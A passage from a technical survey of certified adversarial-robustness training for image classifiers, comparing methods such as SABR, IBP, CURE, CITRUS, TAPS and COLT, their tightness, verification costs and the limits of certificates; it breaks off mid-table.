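Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, train networks to resist several kinds of change at once. An $\ell_2$ ball limits the Euclidean length of the change, and an $\ell_1$ ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. A box fits an $\ell_2$ ball poorly because, at a radius of 0.5, the smallest box around the ball lets every pixel change by half the brightness range at once, while the ball lets only one pixel change that much. Their method, CURE, therefore runs the attack inside the $\ell_2$ ball and propagates a tiny box around the result. They tested ratios $\lambda$ up to 0.01 and chose $10^{-5}$, which makes this part of the training almost purely adversarial.

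CURE combines the loss of this tiny box with the usual SABR loss in several ways. The simplest, CURE-Random, uses one loss for half of each batch and the other loss for the rest. The full version, CURE-Scratch, trains on the higher of the two losses, adds a term that makes the bounds for both kinds of change similar, and mixes in updates from ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with radii of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 1 for $\ell_1$, the results were:

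| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified, $\ell_\infty$ | Certified, $\ell_2$ | Certified, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Tiny $\ell_2$ box only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Random | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 26.3% |

Most of the gain over SABR comes from training on both kinds of box. The other techniques in CURE-Scratch add about two points to the accuracy against all three kinds of change and also preserve more of the $\ell_\infty$ accuracy. On MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, CURE-Scratch raised the accuracy against all three from 38.5% to 70.5%.

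A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker applies to many images, for instance because there is no time to compute one for each. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduces CITRUS, a method for training against such attacks. It first finds an adversarial perturbation $v_j$ for each image $x_j$ in a batch. It then trains on image $x_i$ with small boxes around $x_i+v_j$ for every other image $j$, but not around $x_i+v_i$. The reasoning is that a perturbation harmful to several images must harm at least one image other than $x_i$, so the perturbations found for the other images approximate those that harm several. In a batch of five, each image gets four boxes, and the computation grows with the square of the batch size.

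Xu and Singh certified the networks on groups of five images. For each group, a verifier computed a lower bound on the accuracy under the worst shared perturbation, and they reported the average of these bounds over the test set.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Standard, SABR | Standard, CITRUS | Certified, SABR | Certified, CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.24% | 83.45% | 65.38% | 66.98% |
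| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 52.38% | 63.12% | 41.57% | 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.85% | 35.62% | 21.53% | 26.27% |

The increase in standard accuracy comes mainly from omitting each image's own box. When Xu and Singh added it back on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, standard accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, slightly below that of SABR, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. An image's own adversarial example produces a far higher loss than the perturbations borrowed from other images, so it dominates training. But the resulting guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover an attacker who can tailor the change to each image. Xu and Singh warn that this guarantee could create a false sense of security where such attacks are feasible.

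Small boxes have also been useful outside classification. A variational autoencoder compresses an input to a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, draws a sample from it, and reconstructs the input from the sample. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) trains such networks so that the reconstruction error provably stays below a limit with high probability. Its method, CIVET, normally propagates the whole perturbation region through the first half of the network to get intervals for the mean and standard deviation of each hidden number. It then chooses a box of hidden values that contains most of the probability under every distribution within those intervals, and propagates this box through the second half.

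In a variant, Xu and colleagues replace the whole input region with a small box. They use an attack with radius $0.9\epsilon$ to search for the change that damages the reconstruction most, then propagate a box of half-width $0.1\epsilon$ around the result through the network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this lowered the mean squared error on unaltered images from 0.0062 to 0.0054, compared with 0.0041 for a network trained without regard for robustness. The certified error fell only slightly, from 0.0153 to 0.0151. Xu and colleagues describe this as preliminary testing and report it only for this setting.

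## What changes in a network trained on small boxes

If small boxes reduce over-regularisation, SABR-trained networks should differ from IBP-trained ones in their losses, gradients and weights as well as test accuracy. Müller and colleagues looked for these differences in CIFAR-10 networks trained for $\epsilon=2/255$, and Mao and colleagues later measured tightness over a wider range of radii and methods.

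### The gap between robust and standard loss

When the input box is centred on the image, the gap between the robust loss and the ordinary loss measures how much of the robust loss comes from interval width. In the earlier two-class example with a centre of −2, the gap is 2.92 at a radius of 5 and would be 0.07 at a radius of 0.5.

Müller and colleagues measured each network's loss at the box size it was trained with, and found a significantly smaller gap for SABR ($\lambda=0.05$) than for IBP. Narrowing the intervals therefore reduces the loss less in SABR training. The SABR-trained network also had a much lower loss on unaltered images.

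Part of the difference in the gap comes from box size alone. On any network, shrinking a box around a fixed centre can't raise its Box loss, so the IBP-trained network would also have a smaller gap at $\lambda=0.05$. The comparison shows how heavily each training loss penalises interval width, but not how much the two networks differ. The lower loss on unaltered images is better evidence of a difference between the networks because it doesn't involve a box.

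### Gradient alignment

A training loss can only improve accuracy if its gradient points in a useful direction. For the same two training methods, Müller and colleagues computed the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the weights and compared it with the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss, first on unaltered images and then on adversarial examples. They measured the agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. The averages over the test set were:

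| Robust-loss gradient compared with | IBP | SABR, $\lambda=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on unaltered images | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Gradient on adversarial examples | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The cosine has a direct interpretation for a small step of plain gradient descent. A step along the IBP gradient lowers the ordinary loss by 56% of what a step of the same length along the ordinary gradient would achieve. For SABR, the figure is 81%. (The Adam optimiser, which they used for training, rescales the gradient for each weight, so its steps don't follow this rule exactly.)

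SABR's higher similarity to the adversarial gradient partly follows from its definition, since the SABR loss becomes the adversarial loss as $\lambda$ approaches 0. The similarity to the ordinary gradient is more informative, because the small box lies near an adversarial example and, at $\lambda=0.05$, usually doesn't contain the original image. However, each column comes from a different network. Computing both robust losses on the same weights would show how much of the difference comes from the loss and how much from the network trained with it.

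### ReLU activation states

IBP training tends to switch units off, so the share of active units is another sign of how strongly it regularises a network. Müller and colleagues counted active units on single images, then used Box to find which units were active, inactive or unstable over the whole perturbation region. The percentages are averages over all layers and test images.

| Training | Active on single images | Active over the region | Inactive over the region | Unstable |
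|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

The SABR-trained network has 37% more active units than the IBP-trained one and almost as many as the PGD-trained one, so SABR recovers nearly all the activity lost under IBP. It has about one-eighteenth as many unstable units as the PGD-trained network, which makes it easier to verify because branch and bound has far fewer units to split.

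Box overstates the number of unstable units, though, because its interval for a unit can contain zero even if the unit never switches. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that retrains the main methods under common settings, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) therefore also computed a lower bound by sampling 50 random changes per image and counting the units that switched. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the true share lies between 0.97% and 1.26% for IBP and between 1.37% and 2.82% for SABR, so SABR has between 1.1 and 2.9 times as many unstable units.

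The MNIST results cast doubt on active units as a general measure of regularisation. At $\epsilon=0.1$, MTL-IBP and TAPS (a method that uses Box for the early layers and an attack for the later ones) left fewer units active than IBP did, but had higher standard and certified accuracy. A network may not need many active units for an easy task. MTL-IBP and TAPS kept more units active at $\epsilon=0.3$ than at $\epsilon=0.1$, but IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods kept more units active at the larger radius.

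### Tightness and the propagated radius

Tightness, the ratio of the exact output width to the Box width, measures more directly how far the weights have adapted to interval bounds. Mao and colleagues trained three-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values of $\lambda$ and a range of radii $\epsilon$. They found that tightness depended mainly on the propagated radius $\lambda\epsilon$ and much less on $\epsilon$. A network trained with a small $\lambda$ at a large $\epsilon$ was about as tight as one trained with a large $\lambda$ at a small $\epsilon$ if $\lambda\epsilon$ was the same.

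This makes sense because only the propagated box contributes interval width to the loss. The full radius $\epsilon$ determines how far the attack can move the box, but has no direct effect on its width. The same pattern appeared on MNIST, except that at radii above 0.2, tightness for a given propagated radius was slightly higher when $\epsilon$ was smaller.

They also varied $\lambda$ alone, using CNN7 at 2/255. Tightness fell sharply as $\lambda$ decreased from 1. Standard and certified accuracy both rose until $\lambda$ reached 0.4, where tightness dropped below 0.5.

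For a comparison between methods, they used the four-layer network described earlier. Adding SABR to those results gives:

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
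| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At each radius, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises, but certified accuracy does not always. At 2/255, SABR certifies 6.4 points more than IBP but 4.3 points less than IBP-R, which regularises even less. At 8/255, SABR certifies 3.3 points more than IBP-R, and its tightness is almost the same as IBP's.

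The SABR results fit the dependence on $\lambda\epsilon$. If these networks used the $\lambda$ values that Müller and colleagues published, SABR propagated boxes of radius 5.6/255 in the 8/255 setting and 0.2/255 in the 2/255 setting. As expected, tightness in the 8/255 setting lies between that of IBP-trained networks at 2/255 (0.803) and 8/255 (0.977). In the 2/255 setting, where the propagated radius would be well below the smallest IBP radius in the table, tightness is much lower, also as expected.

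### Why SABR resembles IBP at large radii

SABR could keep tightness low at 8/255 by using a small $\lambda$ there too, but this would lower certified accuracy. A larger perturbation region makes more units unstable and is harder to verify. The network therefore needs stronger regularisation to remain certifiable, so SABR has to train on most of the box.

Later tuning by Mao, Balauca and Vechev enlarged SABR's boxes in three of the four settings for which they list these hyperparameters. On MNIST, the propagated radius rose from 0.04 to 0.08 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and from 0.18 to 0.24 for $\epsilon=0.3$. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it rose from 0.2/255 to 0.3/255. Two of these increases came from training at a larger $\epsilon$ than the test radius, with $\lambda$ unchanged. In the fourth setting, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they kept $\lambda=0.7$.

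SABR isn't the only method that needs more regularisation at large radii. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) studied losses that mix an adversarial term with a Box term computed on the full region. For MTL-IBP, the best weight on the Box term was between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, but around 0.5 at 8/255. They attribute the difference to branch and bound being less effective against larger perturbations.

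Small boxes still help at 8/255, but almost entirely in standard accuracy. In the runs by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, SABR's standard accuracy was 4.2 points higher than IBP's, while their certified accuracies differed by less than 0.1 points. The four-layer networks show the same pattern, with differences of 6 points in standard accuracy and 0.2 in certified accuracy.

### Whether weaker regularisation causes the accuracy gain

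Müller and colleagues tested the effect of box size by varying only $\lambda$. Comparisons between methods can't isolate this effect, because the methods also differ in their attacks, penalties and other settings. As $\lambda$ fell, accuracy under attack rose along with standard accuracy, so small boxes don't merely trade robustness for standard accuracy. The effect was stronger in a narrower version of CNN7, as one would expect if wide boxes use up capacity, which a small network has less of.

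The gain in certified accuracy also depended on the verifier. As $\lambda$ fell, the share of images that Box could certify dropped quickly. DeepPoly's share dropped more slowly, despite the networks' higher accuracy. Only the complete verifier MN-BaB certified more images at first. Weaker regularisation therefore produces networks that are more accurate and more robust, but certifying the improvement requires a verifier that can handle looser bounds.

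Reducing $\lambda$ lowers the interval error, but it also lets the box move further from the original image, which gives the attack more influence on training. The experiment on box placement partly separates these two effects. Training on an equally small box centred on the original image gave slightly higher standard accuracy than SABR, but less than half the certified accuracy. Reducing the interval error is therefore enough to raise standard accuracy, but not to make the network robust across the whole region.

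Showing that lower tightness causes the gain is harder. Mao, Balauca and Vechev report a perfect negative correlation between tightness and certified accuracy among their certifiably trained networks at small radii, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At large radii, the relationship was unclear, and networks of similar tightness could differ significantly in certified accuracy. The correlation also can't extend to arbitrarily low tightness. PGD-trained networks have the lowest tightness, but the verifier couldn't certify them on any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. None of these experiments changed tightness while keeping the box and the attack fixed, so lower tightness could be a by-product of whatever improves accuracy.

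Results with other losses make it more plausible that the weaker influence of interval bounds on training is the cause. MTL-IBP and the related CC-IBP, which mixes logit differences instead of losses, propagate a box over the full region but give its bounds a small weight. After careful tuning, De Palma and colleagues obtained similar combinations of standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR. The box therefore doesn't have to be small, as long as the interval error has less influence on training.

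Müller and colleagues had explained SABR's success somewhat differently, arguing that its loss is closer to the true worst-case loss. They measured how close on small MNIST networks trained with IBP and SABR at $\epsilon=0.1$, using an exact solver on 100 test images. The SABR estimate of the worst-case logit difference was generally closer to the exact value than either the Box bound or the value found by a strong PGD attack, although it often missed the true worst case.

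De Palma and colleagues then checked whether a closer approximation gives better networks. They set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation and trained on the rest with five mixing weights or values of $\lambda$ per radius. They could not compute the exact worst-case loss, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference of 100 validation images to get a tighter upper bound on it. For each method, they chose as best the network with the lowest sum of ordinary loss and branch-and-bound loss.

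Matching the training loss to the branch-and-bound loss often did not produce the best network. At 2/255, training losses above the branch-and-bound value gave better results. Branch and bound never underestimates the worst-case loss, so these training losses were also above the true worst case, and some excess regularisation was therefore useful. At 8/255, networks did better with training losses below the branch-and-bound value. This may explain how SABR gained 6 points of standard accuracy on the four-layer network with hardly any change in tightness. Box was already almost exact on that network, which left little interval error to remove, so the gain probably came from no longer penalising the full worst case.

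## An unsound training loss and a sound proof

The SABR loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, but a verifier can still prove that a SABR-trained network is robust, because the proof doesn't use the training loss. Gradient descent uses the loss only to find a set of weights. The verifier then checks the network with those final weights, and each proof covers the whole perturbation region of one test input.

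### How the loss can be too low

Take a network with a single input $x$, an original value of 0 and a perturbation region from −1 to 1. Let the wrong logit minus the correct one be

$$g(x) = 2.5\,\max(0,-x) + 1.5\,\max(0,x) - 2.$$

This difference is −2 at the original input and rises towards both ends of the region, to −0.5 at $x=1$ and 0.5 at $x=-1$. The network therefore misclassifies inputs near −1. If PGD starts at a positive $x$, it moves to $x=1$, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the small box is $[0.8,\,1]$. Box gives an upper bound of −0.5, which is correct for every input in the small box, so the SABR loss is 0.47. The true worst-case loss is 0.97, at $x=-1$, which lies outside the small box.

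Training may still correct this error later, because PGD starts at a new random point in each epoch and any negative start leads to $x=-1$. Kaulen and colleagues run only one attack per image at each step to save computation, and argue that the changing starting points give a good approximation of the worst-case loss over all of training.

If the error remains after training, the network gets no false certificate. A verifier has to bound $g$ over all of $[-1,1]$, and no sound bound can be below 0.5. A complete verifier would find the counterexample at $x=-1$. A poor training loss can reduce the number of images a verifier certifies, but it can't make a certificate wrong.

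Even a sound training loss doesn't certify test images. In IBP training, each loss value applies to one training image and the current weights, which the next gradient step changes. IBP-trained networks therefore need a separate proof for every test image, just as SABR-trained ones do.

### Covering the region with small boxes

In principle, SABR could get a sound loss by covering the region with small boxes and training on the highest of their losses. Each coordinate needs $1/\lambda$ boxes, rounded up, so $d$ coordinates need about $(1/\lambda)^d$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\lambda=0.1$, this is $10^{3072}$ boxes.

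Larger boxes don't solve the problem. The region has $2^d$ corners, and a box with $\lambda<1$ contains at most one of them, so even at $\lambda=0.99$, covering the region takes $2^{3072}$ boxes, or about $10^{925}$.

Complete verifiers such as MN-BaB avoid this number because they bound the whole region at once instead of dividing it into small boxes. Only where the bound is too weak do they split the problem into cases, by whether a ReLU is active or inactive. The number of cases can also grow exponentially, but on a network with few unstable ReLUs the proof often succeeds long before the number gets that large.

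### Adversarial patches

Covering the allowed changes is practical when an attacker has fewer options. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can place a small square anywhere on the image and give its pixels any values. For each location, the possible images form a box in which the pixels under the patch range from 0 to 1 and all others are fixed. An $n\times n$ patch on an $m\times m$ image has $(m-n+1)^2$ locations, so a $5\times5$ patch on a CIFAR-10 image needs 784 boxes. For a fixed patch size, the number of boxes grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels in the image.

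Chiang and colleagues trained some networks on all locations and others on a sample. For the sample, they either drew locations at random or used a second network, a U-Net, to predict which locations would give the worst bounds. At test time, they always checked every location. The results for $5\times5$ patches on CIFAR-10 were:

| Locations per image at each training step | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
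|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 1 random | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 10 random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 chosen with the U-Net | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| Sampled, larger network | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |

Training on a sample of locations thus combined an unsound loss with a sound certificate two years before SABR. Compared with training on all locations, it raised standard accuracy and lowered certified accuracy on the same networks. But it took so much less computation that Chiang and colleagues could train a larger network, which had the highest standard and certified accuracy. Training that network on all locations would have taken almost 15 days.

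Random sampling works better for patches than for $\ell_\infty$ regions because there are so few boxes to sample from. Sampling ten random locations per step for 200 epochs gives 2,000 boxes per image, more than twice the number of possible locations. SABR training can visit only a negligible share of the boxes that would cover an $\ell_\infty$ region, so it has to use an attack to choose which ones to visit.

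### Rotations and other geometric changes

A rotation changes almost every pixel, but it has only one parameter, the angle. DeepG, the system introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), therefore divides the range of parameters, such as angles or shifts, into a few pieces and encloses all the images each piece can produce. The number of pieces depends on the parameters, not on the number of pixels.

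DeepG also follows a heuristic search with a rigorous calculation to compute sound linear lower and upper bounds on each pixel's value over each piece. For the lower bound, it samples some parameter values and fits a line below the resulting pixel values. The line may be too high between the samples, so DeepG computes a limit on how far it can exceed the pixel's value and lowers it by that amount. For one pixel and rotation angles $\varphi$ from 0 to $\pi/4$, the fitted line $1.07-0.9\varphi$ was too high by at most 0.10, which gave the sound lower bound $0.97-0.9\varphi$.

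Müller and colleagues cite DeepG as an earlier method that propagates subsets of the allowed changes, but DeepG does this to certify networks after training. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, write that no earlier work had included deterministic geometric certification in training because the verifiers were too slow. Their verifier runs on GPUs and is 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, which made such training possible.

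### Comparison with exact worst-case values

Without a guarantee, the SABR loss is only an estimate of the worst-case loss. Its possible error still has limits. The small box contains the adversarial example and lies inside the full region, so the SABR loss can't be lower than the loss at the adversarial example or higher than the IBP loss:

$$L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),t)\;\le\;L_{\mathrm{SABR}}\;\le\;L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

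This assumes that the attack and the box use the same batch-normalisation values, and that training doesn't use ReLU shrinking. The true worst-case loss lies between the same two limits, but it can be higher or lower than the SABR loss.

For a fixed network and adversarial example, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 moves the SABR loss continuously from the lower limit to the upper one, so the loss equals the true worst-case loss at some $\lambda$. In the one-input example, with the adversarial example at $x=1$, this happens at $\lambda=0.7$. This value differs between images and changes as the weights change, so a single fixed $\lambda$ will be too low for some images and too high for others.

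Müller and colleagues' comparison with exact values on MNIST shows errors in both directions. Their networks had only two convolutional layers and one linear layer, and SABR used $\lambda=0.1$. They computed the exact values with mixed-integer linear programming, which uses a variable that must be 0 or 1 to represent whether each ReLU is on or off. This method is too slow for networks like CNN7.

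SABR's estimates were often too low, but on average they were closer to the exact values than the Box bounds, which were especially loose on the SABR-trained network. The estimates were also closer than the results of a PGD attack with 50 steps and three restarts for each wrong class, which is much stronger than the attack inside SABR, with eight steps from a single start.

SABR probably does better because two errors partly cancel. The attack may miss the worst input, which makes the estimate too low, while the interval error in the small box raises it. How well they cancel depends on $\lambda$, and the comparison covers only one value of $\lambda$ on small networks.

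### Why small boxes need precise verifiers

SABR training does not directly keep the Box bounds on the full region narrow. At $\lambda=0.05$, that region is 20 times as wide as the box used in training. A network can therefore be robust and have a low SABR loss while its Box bounds over the full region are far too loose to prove robustness.

The two-neuron network with logit difference $h_1+h_2-3$ is such a case. Its SABR loss at $\lambda=0.1$ is close to the true worst-case loss, so training would change the weights little. Box can't certify this network, but DeepPoly can, because it tracks how $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the inputs.

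This is why the verifiers gave different results when Müller and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.0125 to 1 on CIFAR-10. At $\lambda=1$, Box, DeepPoly and MN-BaB certified nearly the same share of the first 1,000 test images. As $\lambda$ fell, Box's share fell the most, even though training used Box. DeepPoly's fell less because it represents linear layers and stable ReLUs exactly and loses precision only at unstable ones. MN-BaB can also split the unstable ReLUs, so its share at first rose with the networks' accuracy and fell only once the training boxes were too small. The pattern was the same at both radii.

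Müller and colleagues suggest that the extra accuracy may depend on complex interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures. The two-neuron example shows a simple interaction of this kind, in which the neurons can't reach their highest values together. IBP training would penalise this interaction, whereas SABR training largely doesn't, so the verifier has to account for it.

Results from Kaulen and colleagues show how much the choice of verifier matters. They retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings and certified them with CROWN (also called DeepPoly), without branch and bound.

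| Training | $\epsilon$ | Standard accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.4% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.7% | 46.3% | 64.1% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.0% | 33.6% | 36.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 51.7% | 34.5% | 38.8% |

At 2/255, SABR has lower certified accuracy than IBP when CROWN is the only verifier. With MN-BaB, Müller and colleagues certified 62.8% for their own SABR-trained network, which is higher than the IBP-trained network's accuracy under attack. Without complete verifiers, SABR would have seemed to raise standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, where SABR trains on much larger boxes, CROWN alone certifies an accuracy within a percentage point of MN-BaB's 35.1%.

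Better verification doesn't account for SABR's whole lead over older methods, however. When Müller and colleagues certified a published CROWN-IBP network for 2/255 with MN-BaB, its certified accuracy rose to 58.2%, compared with the 54.0% that its authors had reported using Box. Its accuracy under attack was 59.6%, so no verifier could have raised it to the 62.6% that SABR reached in the same comparison. (The published network's standard accuracy didn't quite match the figure in its paper.)

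### The cost of verification

Relying on a complete verifier moves much of the computation from training to certification. Kaulen and colleagues certified networks with αβ-CROWN on H100 graphics processors, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each training method, they used the configurations on its Pareto front, meaning those that no other configuration beats on both standard and certified accuracy. The average times per test image, in seconds, were:

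| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 11.7 | 37.4 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 15.5 | 45.7 |

SABR networks took the longest to verify in all three settings. Verification was slowest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to complete verifiers having their largest advantage over incomplete ones in that setting. Certifying the 11 SABR configurations there took 1,585 hours, or about 144 hours per network.

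On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced SABR's total to 227 hours and MTL-IBP's from 1,311 to 208 hours. Certified accuracy was somewhat lower, but the Pareto fronts hardly changed, so the shorter limit was enough to tell which configurations were best. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds per image, which halved SABR's total from 888 to 445 hours. The CIFAR-10 totals fell by a factor of seven for SABR and six for MTL-IBP, although Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold.

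In the SABR totals, about 86% of the original computation was spent after the first 100 seconds on roughly one image in 16. The shorter limit cut the average time per image by about 44 seconds, and it can save at most 900 seconds on any image, so at least 4.9% of the images must have run past 100 seconds. The share can't be above 7.4%, because each of these images uses 100 seconds under the shorter limit and the average over all images was 7.4 seconds.

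Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop training methods that produce networks verifiable with little computation, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. They warn that the computation now required could restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters. A long time limit also makes it harder to tell whether a higher certified accuracy comes from the training method or from the computation used for the proof.

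The case is weaker if fast verification means no branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues compared the rankings of the SABR configurations on the Pareto fronts under CROWN and under complete verification. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.84 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 0.67 at 2/255 and 0.39 on TinyImageNet, which had only seven configurations. Training for CROWN alone would also favour the stronger regularisation that SABR was designed to avoid. A short run of branch and bound seems a better compromise, since it keeps most of the benefit of small boxes.

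### What a certificate leaves open

Even with a long time limit, some images remain undecided. On the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, MN-BaB proved that the SABR-trained network was robust on 62.57% of the images and found no adversarial example for 65.76%, which left 319 images undecided. At 8/255, only 45 were undecided. Undecided images count as failures, so they lower certified accuracy without making any certificate unsound.

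A certificate also applies to only one input. High certified accuracy on a test set suggests that the network is robust on many similar images, but guaranteeing robustness for a new image requires running the verifier again. For the SABR networks at 2/255, each run would take 52 seconds on average with the 1,000-second limit, which is too slow for many uses.

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that a certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same class would get a certificate for every image. Certified accuracy counts only test images with correct predictions, so this classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10. After deployment, however, the correct class is usually unknown.

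A certificate also doesn't show whether someone has altered the image. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, a certificate of radius $\epsilon$ around the received image also covers the original, so the attack hasn't changed the predicted class, although that class may have been wrong from the start. An attacker who can make larger changes might produce an image that the verifier certifies for the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend giving access only to trusted users.

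Finally, the guarantee covers only the chosen kind of change. Shifting an image by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, and an adversarial patch can turn a black pixel white. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate of radius 8/255 covers neither, so each kind of change needs its own proof. For geometric changes, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG in *Certified geometric robustness*. It certifies networks against rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and they report that it is more precise and efficient than earlier methods.

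## Other ways to weaken the interval loss

Other methods reduce the influence of interval error on training without using a small box. They start from the full perturbation region but stop the intervals partway through the network, penalise only the unstable ReLUs, or give the Box loss a small weight next to an adversarial loss. Several of them are about as accurate as SABR, so a small box isn't needed to reach that accuracy.

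### Splitting the network: COLT and TAPS

Interval error builds up layer by layer, so one remedy is to stop using intervals before the last layer. COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) cuts the network in two. It encloses all the values that can reach the cut in a zonotope, the shape that DeepZ uses, and runs a PGD attack inside it to find the hidden values that give the highest loss. The attack changes the hidden values directly, so it may find a combination that no input can produce. Training makes the second part of the network robust to these combinations too.

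Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, point out that COLT can't train the layers before and after the cut together. The gradient reaches only the weights after the cut, because nothing links the attack's result to the edges of the zonotope. COLT therefore trains in stages, starting with the cut at the input, where the method is ordinary adversarial training, and gradually moving it deeper. Training a four-layer network this way takes almost two days. The layers before the cut never learn to keep the bounds narrow, which is consistent with the very low tightness of COLT networks and makes these networks hard to verify.

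Mao and colleagues propose TAPS (Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks), which also cuts the network but trains all of it at once. Box propagation carries the full perturbation region through the first part, giving one interval per neuron at the cut. PGD then searches the box formed by these intervals, separately for each wrong class $i$, to maximise the logit difference $y_i-y_t$. The resulting values replace the upper bounds $u_i$ in the robust cross-entropy loss.

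Suppose a hidden value $z$ lies in $[-1,1]$ at the cut, and the second part computes the logit difference

$$\max(0,z)+\max(0,-z)-1.5 .$$

Box bounds each ReLU by 1 and gets an upper bound of 0.5. PGD moves $z$ to 1 or −1 and finds the true maximum, −0.5. TAPS thus removes the interval error of the later layers but keeps the error of the earlier ones, because the hidden box can still contain values that no input produces. PGD may also miss the worst hidden point, which makes the estimate too low and can offset some of the remaining error. If the second part is a single linear layer, PGD and Box give the same maximum, and TAPS is identical to IBP training.

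### The gradient connector

To train the first part, gradient descent has to know how the loss changes when the hidden box gets narrower. The loss depends on the point $\hat z$ that PGD found, and PGD's result has no useful derivative with respect to the edges of the box. Mao and colleagues therefore define one, which they call the gradient connector. For neuron $i$ with the interval $[\underline z_i,\overline z_i]$, the lower edge receives the gradient at $\hat z_i$ multiplied by

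$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\hat z_i-\underline z_i}{c\,(\overline z_i-\underline z_i)}\Big),$$

and the upper edge follows the mirror image of this rule. The closer the attack came to an edge, the more of the gradient that edge receives. The constant $c$ determines how far from the edge this influence extends.

Suppose the interval is $[0,1]$ and an attack ends at 0.2. With $c=0.5$, the lower edge receives 0.6 of the gradient and the upper edge receives none. With $c=1$, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so training would also move the upper edge, even though the attack ended far from it. As $c$ approaches 0, an edge receives a gradient only if the attack ended exactly on it, so neither edge would receive any in this example. In experiments with different values of $c$, the network fitted the TAPS loss best at $c=0.5$.

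The rule assumes that the edges of one neuron's interval don't affect where the attack ends for another neuron. This assumption is exact for a single PGD step, apart from the random start, and approximate for several steps.

Running a separate attack for each wrong class also matters. A single attack on the cross-entropy loss searches for one point where that loss is high, and it can return a correctly classified point even when the box contains misclassified ones. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$, with one ReLU layer after the cut, training with a single attack collapsed to 31% standard accuracy, compared with 97.9% for separate attacks. The strength of each attack matters much less, since certified accuracy was 93.4% with one PGD step and 93.6% with 20.

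### Precision is not enough

Mao and colleagues expected TAPS to do well because its loss is close to the true worst-case loss. On a small MNIST network, they measured a mean error about five times smaller than SABR's, which was in turn about six times smaller than that of IBP. But they didn't train on the TAPS loss alone. They multiplied it by the IBP loss and adjusted the gradient so that the TAPS part counts five times as much. Varying this weight on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$ shows why the IBP loss is needed:

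| Weight of the TAPS gradient | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss only | 97.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 2.3 |
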